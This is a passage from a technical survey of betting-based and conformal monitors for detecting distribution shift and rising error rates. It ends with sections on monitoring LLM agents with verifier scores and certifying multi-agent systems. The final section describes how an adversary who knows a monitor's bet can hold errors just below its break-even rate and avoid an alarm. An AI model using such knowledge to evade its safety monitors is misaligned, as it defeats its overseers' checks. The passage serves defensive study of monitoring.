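The restarting portfolio's delay grows with the logarithm of $t_0$, the number of normal observations before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that no method whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α can avoid this growth, even when the distributions before and after the shift are known.

Suppose a detector catches a shift within $d$ observations with probability at least $q$ whenever the shift comes between observations $t$ and $2t$. Divide this stretch into $m$ windows of length $d$, where $m$ is $t/d$ rounded down. If there is no shift, the windows' alarm probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$, so at least one window has an alarm probability of at most $\alpha/m$. But if a shift comes at the start of that window, the alarm probability there must be at least $q$.

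The two cases differ only in the $d$ observations inside the window. Let $I$ be the relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the old one, which measures the evidence in one observation. The $d$ observations must provide enough evidence to raise the probability of an alarm from $\alpha/m$ to $q$, and this requires

$$d\,I \ge q\ln\frac{m}{\alpha} - \ln 2.$$

As $t$ grows, so does $m$, and the necessary delay grows like $\ln(t/\alpha)/I$.

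For a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed data, $I$ is 0.5. With α = 0.05, the inequality rules out a detector that catches 90% of shifts within 14 observations at every shift time between 4,000 and 8,000. If the period before the shift is a thousand times longer, it rules out doing so within 25 observations. A long wait before the shift therefore adds an unavoidable but modest detection delay. A rule that controls only the average run length can avoid this added delay.

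### Delays in simulations and on corrupted images

Liu and colleagues compared the restarting portfolio with the conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues and with a standard conformal martingale. They used an alarm threshold of 20, with 1,000 reference scores for sudden shifts and 2,000 for gradual ones. The table gives median delays over 100 runs.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Normal observations first | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Standard martingale |
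|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, 1 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Sudden, 1 | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| Sudden, 1 | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Sudden, 2 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| Sudden, 2 | 4,000 | 30 | 122 | 141 |
| Gradual, 0.015 per observation | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| Gradual, 0.015 per observation | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |

The restarting portfolio had almost no advantage over the conditional martingale when the shift was there from the start, but it was two to four times as fast when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations. After a long wait, the conditional martingale was only slightly faster than the standard one, so slow adaptation delayed it much more than contamination would have.

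The results on ImageNet-C were similar. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting portfolio and 245 for the conditional martingale. The restarting portfolio detected 82% of the corruptions within 100 images, and the other two methods detected none that quickly. The improvement was smallest for digital corruptions, which were the hardest group for every method.

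On 1,100 simulated streams of 4,500 normal observations each, with reference sets of 10 to 5,000 scores, the restarting portfolio raised two false alarms and the conditional martingale raised three. The methods are evidently more conservative than necessary, which supports Kuang and Xia's case for exact odds.

Computation is a more practical obstacle, because the time needed for $T$ observations grows slightly faster than $T^2$. The fast implementation by Liu and colleagues processed 12,000 observations in 43 seconds but used 7.8 gigabytes of memory, and they estimate that a machine with 32 gigabytes can handle roughly 20,000 in a single run. A busy service would reach that number within hours, so it would have to score only a sample of its inputs or restart the monitor. Each restart that allows a new 5% chance of a false alarm increases the overall chance of one.

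### Learning what to bet on

All these monitors bet on a score that the user fixed beforehand. For photographs, entropy is a reasonable choice. Text can change in so many ways that a broad score may react weakly to each, while a narrow one may miss the change that happens.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler learn the score during monitoring. Before each new observation $X_t$, the gambler looks at all the earlier ones, estimates when a shift may have happened, and trains a classifier to tell the observations before that time from those after it. The classifier's output $f_t$ is the new score. The gambler's return is the score of the new observation minus the average score over a calibration set $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ of normal examples:

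$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(Z_i).$$

Each bet multiplies the capital by $1 + \lambda r_t$, where λ is the stake, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.5. A Shiryaev–Roberts statistic accumulates the results.

If the classifier scores the new observation 0.9 and the calibration examples 0.4 on average, the return is 0.5, and the bet multiplies the capital by 1.25. Without a shift, the classifier has learned only noise, and the return averages about zero.

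In one version, the classifier works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent texts and images. In another, it works on a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about each observation. To produce the questions, the language model first lists key phrases for every past observation, and a clustering algorithm groups the phrases into topics. A statistical procedure then finds the topics whose frequency has changed most, and the language model turns these into questions. The classifier uses the answers to at most four of them. An ensemble averages the statistics of the two versions.

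Zhou and colleagues tested these monitors on three collections of data:

- Restaurant reviews, in which the share that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance rose from 52% to 88%.
- Photographs of seabirds, in which the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%.
- Drafts of clinical notes by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, together with the clinicians' edits, from the 60 days before and after an update of the scribe's model in February 2026.

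For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran conformal martingales with fixed scores. They show the detection delays as curves, and the ranking differs between the datasets. On the reviews, the language-model version was fastest and only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the shift. It soon checked whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. On the bird photographs, the ensemble was fastest, followed by the language-model version. On the clinical notes, where the update changed the whole structure of the drafts, the ensemble and the embedding version were fastest.

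One of the fixed monitors on the reviews scored each review by its similarity to a written description of a review about ambiance. It was slow to detect the change, so even a user who guesses the change correctly may fail to express it as a useful score. On the yellow bills, a fixed monitor that also used a written description did about as well as the embedding version. The fixed monitors were at a disadvantage because all methods had only 30 calibration examples, and the fixed monitors used half of them to define the score and the other half to start the p-values. Larger reference sets might narrow the gap.

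The language model's questions also help explain an alarm. In one stream of clinical notes, the share of edits that removed unnecessary or irrelevant content fell from 91% to 68% after the update. Many of the rheumatologists also said that the new drafts contained less unnecessary information. The vendor had said the update was meant to improve rheumatology notes but had not disclosed what it changed. The median language-model fee was \$13.59 for a stream of these notes and \$2.26 for a stream of reviews. The language model must also stay the same, because an unannounced update to it could look like a shift in the data.

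### What a small calibration set guarantees

The false-alarm guarantee for learned bets is weaker than the others. The average over the calibration set approximates the true average of the score, so the bets are only approximately fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length reaches its target in the limit as the calibration set grows. The proof requires that the classifiers are not too complex and that the gambler never trains on the calibration examples. It does not establish how large the calibration set must be.

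They investigated this by simulation, with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 examples. The average run length was above its target in nearly every case, but fell short with 10 calibration examples and a target of 10,000 observations. With 30 examples and a target of 300, the false alarm times had much the same distribution as if the gambler knew the true average.

This is encouraging for monitors that someone inspects every few hundred observations. If false alarms must be rarer, 30 examples may be too few, because a small error in the average has more time to add up. The average run length is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a hospital has only one. An unlucky set can bring false alarms much earlier, and the theorem does not limit how early. The taxed bets of Shaer and colleagues protect against this, since their guarantee holds for at least 95% of reference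 sets when $\delta = 0.05$.

### Changes that do no harm

The monitors raised an alarm even though the scribe's update improved the notes, because a test for any change in the data cannot distinguish an improvement from a failure. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed that conformal test martingales do not in general separate harmful shifts from benign ones. They also found that the martingales can miss harmful shifts. In simulations where the class proportions changed early in deployment, only a small fraction of 50 martingales detected a shift that lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Detection was even worse when the shift was present from the start, because a stream made up entirely of shifted data is exchangeable.

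One remedy is to change the hypothesis to permit the expected changes. Suppose the parcel depot starts to receive more large boxes. The model makes bigger errors on large boxes, so an ordinary martingale would soon grow, even though the model estimates each kind of box as well as before. Statisticians call this a covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

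Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed weighted conformal test martingales for this case. Each observation gets a weight $w(x)$ that says how much more common inputs like $x$ have become. The p-value is then a share of the total weight instead of a share of the observations:

$$p = \frac{\text{total weight of the observations with scores at least as large as the new one's}}{\text{total weight of all observations}},$$

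where both totals include the new observation. The proof resembles the one for ordinary p-values. Once we know the unordered bag of observations, the probability that a given one came last is proportional to its weight, because the last observation came from the new mix of inputs.

Suppose three of the depot's nine calibration parcels were large boxes, with errors of 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 kg, and large boxes now make up two-thirds of deliveries instead of one-third. Each large box therefore gets a weight of 2 and each small one a weight of 0.5. For a new large box with an error of 1.0 kg, the ordinary p-value is 3/10 = 0.3. The total weight, including the new box, is 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 2 = 11. The new box and the two with larger errors have a combined weight of 6, so the weighted p-value is 6/11, or about 0.55. It is higher because the error, though large compared with those of parcels overall, is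 ordinary for a large box. If the camera fails and errors on large boxes increase, the weighted p-values will still become small.

The method's weak point is its weights, which a user rarely knows and has to estimate from the inputs. Poor estimates could make a harmless shift look harmful. The method also fails for inputs unlike any in the old data, because their weight is so large that the new observation outweighs all the others and its p-value doesn't reflect the model's error.

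The algorithms of Prinster and colleagues adapt to mild covariate shifts as the data arrive and raise an alarm for harmful shifts. They also diagnose whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the inputs have moved too far from the old ones for the monitor to adapt. The right response depends on the cause, because a changed relation makes the old labels misleading, while unfamiliar inputs mainly call for new data. On real datasets, the algorithms performed better than the leading alternatives.

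### Betting on the model's losses

A more direct approach ignores changes in the data and bets on the model's mistakes. This is the idea of tracking a model's risk, meaning its average loss. The user chooses a loss $L_t$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and the highest average loss $r$ that is tolerable. The gambler bets that the loss is higher:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t (L_t - r)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le 1/r.$$

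As long as the expected loss given the past is at most $r$, no such bet is favourable. By Ville's inequality, the capital then reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The argument does not require exchangeability or a reference set, so the inputs may change every day. An improvement in the model only reduces the gambler's capital.

Suppose a hospital tolerates an error rate of 10% and wants to detect a rise to 25%. The best bet multiplies the capital by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 after an error and 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 after a correct prediction. If the error rate rises to 25%, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.09 per prediction on average, so the capital reaches 20 times its initial value after about 32 labelled predictions. A rise to 12% is much harder to detect, and even the best bet for it needs about 1,400 labels to reach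 the same multiple.

By the same calculation, if the hospital checks only one prediction in ten, detecting the larger rise takes about 320 patients instead of 32. If true diagnoses arrive three months later, the alarm is also delayed by three months. The checked cases must also be a random sample. If doctors check mainly the cases that look suspicious, the measured error rate will be too high, and the monitor may raise an alarm even though the model has not got worse.

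Monitors that need no labels are still useful as an early warning. When one raises an alarm, the hospital can label a random sample of recent cases and bet on the losses to find out whether the shift matters.

Ordinary work sometimes produces a measure of loss without extra effort. Clinicians already edit the AI scribe's drafts, so the share of a draft that they change could serve as the loss. But Zhou and colleagues point out that clinicians' behaviour can shift as well, for example when they come to trust the scribe too much. They would then edit less even if the drafts were no better, and a monitor that treats edits as losses would register an improvement.

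## Betting monitors and coverage monitors compared on the same data

Betting monitors and coverage monitors can both work from the same record of a predictor's misses, so we can compare them on one stream of data. Suppose a conformal predictor's 90% sets miss the true label 10% of the time, until some change raises the error rate to 20%. We assume that the true labels arrive promptly and that the errors are independent, which is a good approximation if the sets come from a large, fixed calibration sample.

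### The bettor and the single test

The bettor doubles the capital when a set misses and multiplies it by 8/9 when a set covers. At a 10% error rate, this bet is fair:

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.$$

The two multipliers are the likelihood ratios 0.2/0.1 and 0.8/0.9, so this is Kelly's bet for someone who suspects exactly this change. After the rise, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

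$$0.2\ln 2 + 0.8\ln\tfrac{8}{9} \approx 0.044$$

per observation. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so 100-fold growth takes about 104 observations. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 100 without a change is at most 1%.

The statistician fixes a sample size $n$ in advance, counts the errors and tests at the 1% level. At the normal rate, we expect $0.1n$ errors with a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt n$, so the test rejects when the count exceeds $0.1n + 2.33 \times 0.3\sqrt n$. After the rise, the expected count is $0.2n$. The test therefore has even odds of detecting the change when $0.1n = 0.70\sqrt n$, or $n \approx 49$. (This uses the normal approximation. The exact binomial test, which deals in whole errors, needs about 63.)

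The bettor takes about twice as long but can check the evidence after every observation. The comparison also favours the single test because all 49 observations come after the change, which a statistician can't arrange without knowing when the change will come.

If the change comes after 1,000 normal observations, the bettor's log capital has by then fallen by about 0.037 per observation, leaving about 10⁻¹⁶ of the initial capital. Recovering the loss and reaching a capital of 100 takes about (36.7 + 4.6)/0.044, or roughly 930 observations. In that time the predictor makes about 186 errors instead of the promised 93. Restarting the bets avoids most of this delay. A single test on the whole record has an even chance of detecting the change after about 246 post-change observations, but someone would have to choose in advance when to run it.

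### Repeating the test

The statistician could instead repeat the test after every observation and raise an alarm at the first rejection. Each test is valid on its own, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the classical figures for two-sided tests at the 5% level on normally distributed data.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
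|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

At the 1% level, false alarms accumulate more slowly. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the chance of a false alarm for coin tosses in 1969, and Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their table by simulation. With a two-sided test of a fair coin after every toss, the chance was about 3.9% by 50 tosses, 5.6% by 100 and 6.6% by 150. The figures for one-sided tests of a 10% error rate will differ somewhat, but the pattern is the same.

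The chance of a false alarm tends to 100% at any fixed significance level because new data eventually outweigh the old. The test statistics after $n$ and after $100n$ observations have a correlation of only 0.1, so each hundredfold increase in the data adds an almost independent chance of a false alarm.

People do test this way. Pocock surveyed cancer trials and found that 33 of 40 analysed their results before the end, and 22 of 38 had no rule for stopping early. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes the same habit among companies that compare versions of a website. In its simulations with 10,000 observations, false-alarm rates were more than twice the nominal level, even under a stopping policy that included a power calculation.

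Medical researchers handled repeated testing by using a stricter significance level for each test. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with making this approach accessible to clinicians. For ten looks at the data, a level of 1.07% per look keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For twenty looks, Pocock gives 0.75%. These levels depend on the planned number of looks, but a deployed monitor runs with no planned end.

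A monitor with no planned last look can use levels that keep shrinking. Suppose the statistician tests the whole record after 50, 100, 200, 400 observations and so on, using the level $0.01/(k(k+1))$ at the $k$th look. These levels add up to 1%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, the same guarantee as the bettor's. If the change is there from the start, this monitor has about even odds of detecting it by the 100th observation, when both it and the bettor need 21 errors to raise an alarm. If the change comes after 1,000 normal observations, the monitor has about a 90% chance of detecting it at the look after 1,600 observations, well before the unrestarted bettor would typically raise an alarm.

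### Sets that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, responds to errors by changing the sets. In a simple version that Angelopoulos and colleagues call quantile tracking, the set contains every label with a score of at most $q_t$, and after each prediction the threshold moves by

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - 0.1),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With a step size η of 0.05 kg, the parcel depot's threshold rises by 45 g after a miss and falls by 5 g after a hit. These movements balance when one set in ten misses.

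The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data, provided the scores and the first threshold lie between 0 and $B$. The share of misses in the first $T$ predictions then differs from 10% by at most $(B+\eta)/(\eta T)$. This follows because the threshold stays within a bounded range. Above $B$ the set contains everything and cannot miss, so the threshold falls, and below 0 the set is empty and must miss, so the threshold rises. If the depot's errors never exceed 10 kg, the bound after 10,000 parcels is about 2 percentage points.

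On our stream, this method would restore the 10% miss rate without raising an alarm. Suppose the depot's prediction errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 kg, so that a threshold of 2.3 kg gives 10% misses. If the mean error grows by 43%, the same threshold gives 20% misses. The adaptive threshold then climbs to about 3.3 kg over several hundred parcels. Someone who monitors only coverage will see it dip briefly and return to 90%, even though the model has become much worse.

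A predictor can also achieve its target long-run coverage with useless sets. One that lists every possible diagnosis for nine patients out of ten and none for the tenth has 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a constant step size produces similar swings, with the threshold's coverage probability repeatedly returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, even on IID data. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the score function converges, the coverage probability converges too, but small steps also make the threshold slow to respond to a late change.

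The adaptive threshold does contain the evidence that the model has changed. With a constant step size η, the threshold's net change is η times the number of errors beyond 10% of the predictions, so a threshold 1 kg above its starting point means 20 excess errors at the depot. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version of this method as a betting game in which the winnings are used to enlarge the prediction sets instead of to trigger an alarm.

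The adaptive sets' error rate soon returns to 10%, so a bettor who watches them will win little. The bettor should instead watch the errors that the original sets would have made. Timans and colleagues go further and run a separate bettor against every candidate threshold. After the depot's change, the wealth of the bettors against thresholds well below 3.3 kg would grow large, and the user would discard those thresholds. If the user had to discard every threshold, the model would need updating. The false-alarm guarantee holds over time for each threshold separately, so it does not cover a user who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

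### Is betting better for safety?

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues for betting with a table that lists p-values as "invalid" for online monitoring and e-values as "anytime-valid". "Invalid" is correct for an ordinary p-value checked repeatedly without correction, but the worked stream shows that it is too strong as a general rule. The table below compares the monitors, with most values computed by normal approximation.

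| Monitor | Delay if the change is there from the start | Delay after 1,000 normal observations | False alarms without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor, alarm at 100 | 104 | 930 | At most 1% ever |
| One test of the whole record at the 1% level | 49 | 246 | 1% at the chosen time |
| The same test after every observation | 49 or less | 246 or less | Certain eventually |
| Tests at doubling times and shrinking levels | 100 | 600 | At most 1% ever |
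| Adaptive sets | No alarm | No alarm | None |

Betting and p-values are also more closely connected than they appear in Valentin's table. Our bettor doubles the capital when the conformal p-value of the true label is at most 0.1 and multiplies it by 8/9 otherwise. This payoff is a betting function, and with smoothed online p-values the bettor's capital is a conformal test martingale. Conversely, 1 divided by the highest capital so far is an anytime-valid p-value. If the capital peaks at 100 and then falls to 40, this p-value stays at 0.01.

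The tests at doubling times are also bets. A bettor divides a capital of 1 among the looks, staking $1/(k(k+1))$ on rejection at the $k$th look. That rejection has a probability of at most 1% of the stake, so a successful fair bet on it pays at least 100.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) covers models that allow, after every history, any distribution of the next outcome within a polytope (a region with flat sides and finitely many corners). One such model is the claim that the chance of a miss is at most 10%, whatever has happened so far. The paper proves that for every monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, some betting monitor has the same guarantee and never raises its first alarm later. This result can fail for other hypotheses, such as exchangeability when the bettor sees the raw data.

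The choice between e-values and p-values matters less than two other distinctions: whether a guarantee holds at one fixed time or at all times, and whether the method assumes exchangeability or tests it. Ordinary conformal coverage assumes exchangeability and concerns one prediction. A conventional test on a complete log tests exchangeability once, while a conformal test martingale, or the anytime-valid p-value from it, tests it continually. A doctor can use a prediction set with guaranteed coverage to decide which diagnoses to consider for today's patient, and betting on past patients doesn't produce such a set by itself. But anyone who relies on the coverage guarantee for months also needs to test the exchangeability assumption.

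Betting monitors are more convenient than coverage monitors, but not more sensitive. They do not require a schedule for checking the data or independent errors, and the bettor can change the stakes as data arrive. This makes betting a sensible default for continual safety monitoring.

### Experiments on language models and agents

Recent experiments apply betting within a single task. An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as tool calls or pieces of reasoning, and a second model, the verifier, scores each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses finished tasks with known outcomes to estimate how much more probable the scores so far are for failing tasks than for successful ones. This likelihood ratio is a bet against the hypothesis that the task will succeed. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures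 than thresholds on the verifier's scores. On one dataset, stopping flagged tasks early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

The bet is only approximately fair, because the likelihood ratio is an estimate. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore usually replace the threshold 1/α with a cautious upper quantile of the ratio's maximum values, taking one maximum from each successful calibration task. This is essentially conformal calibration applied to a gambler's capital. The method needs at least 59 successful tasks to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence.

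*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares betting monitors with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when the verifier's score first falls below a fixed, calibrated threshold. The test data were mathematics problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and by the much weaker Mistral-7B, and two collections of harmful conversations and texts. On the mathematics problems, the simple rule flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps. The betting monitors caught more wrong solutions, but much later. The simple rule also raised earlier alarms on the harmful content. It caught the largest share of harmful cases in one collection, and a betting monitor caught the largest share in the other.

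The betting monitor with threshold 1/α exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% levels. This is probably because its bets used an estimated ratio, and Ville's inequality guarantees the limit only when the bets are fair.

The choice of signal can matter more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with Mistral's own token probabilities, all the monitors lost power, and the share of wrong solutions caught at a false-alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

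The two papers differ on how well simple thresholds work, and each favours its own method, so the question needs an independent comparison. Both methods' false-alarm guarantees depend on new tasks resembling the calibration tasks, so they can fail if the agent or its users change. Neither monitor is designed to detect such a change.

### What a silent monitor leaves open

The absence of an alarm is not evidence that a system is safe, as Valentin's experiment illustrates. A program estimated a robot's position and gave regions meant to contain it 90% of the time, but the robot drifted in a way the program did not model. A betting monitor checked the regions for 500 steps and raised an alarm if its capital reached 20. The program's model was wrong in every run, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 3 of 20 runs at the baseline drift and in 9 of 20 at twice that drift.

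One reply is to bet in the opposite direction. To show that the error rate is below 20%, the bettor halves the capital after a miss and multiplies it by 9/8 after a hit, which is fair at 20%. If the true rate is 10%, the capital grows 100-fold in about 126 observations, which is positive evidence that the rate is below 20%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same idea to certify the reliability of systems made of several AI agents. Teams watch a dashboard and release the system when the number looks good, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval but not a betting certificate. The certificate also doesn't require missions or components to be independent. But if the rate can vary, a large capital refutes only the claim that the system was unreliable on every mission so far, and doesn't certify that it will be reliable on the next one.

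No test of exchangeability can detect a constant rate of harm. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of its conversations from the first day, the stream can be exchangeable, but a bet on the losses themselves can still reveal the harm.

The opposite problem is that harmless streams are often not exchangeable. Students ask a chatbot different questions before exams, and each message in a conversation depends on the last. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can also come from the model, its retrieval system, its tools, user feedback or its refusal policy. It suggests testing for a change in how each interaction depends on the past. That would avoid many pointless alarms, but it requires a model of normal dependence, which a test of exchangeability does not.

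An attacker who knows the bet can cause excess errors without making the bettor's capital grow. Our bettor's log capital breaks even at an error rate of about 14.5%, so an attacker who holds the rate at 14% causes 40% more errors than promised while the capital tends to shrink. Spreading the capital over several bets helps, because capital placed on a bet designed for a 14% rate grows 100-fold in about 575 observations. If the attacker finds harmful inputs with ordinary scores, no choice of stakes helps, and the monitor needs a different score or random checks that the attacker cannot predict. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) constructs e-processes that keep their false-alarm guarantee when the auditor also adapts, choosing each test case based on earlier results and stopping at any time.

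Betting monitors gather evidence slowly when catastrophes are rare. Suppose we tolerate one catastrophe per million tasks and the true rate is ten times as high. The best bet multiplies the capital by 10 at each catastrophe and loses a little on every other task. It needs about 330,000 tasks and at least three catastrophes to multiply the capital by 100. Showing that the rate is below one in a million is no easier, because a test at the 1% level needs about 4.6 million tasks without a catastrophe.

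Betting on warning signs, such as dangerous actions that a filter blocked, is more practical. If these are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes and their rate also rises tenfold, the bettor needs about 330 tasks instead of 330,000. But the bettor must then assume that blocked actions are linked to catastrophes in this system, which the false-alarm guarantee does not establish.
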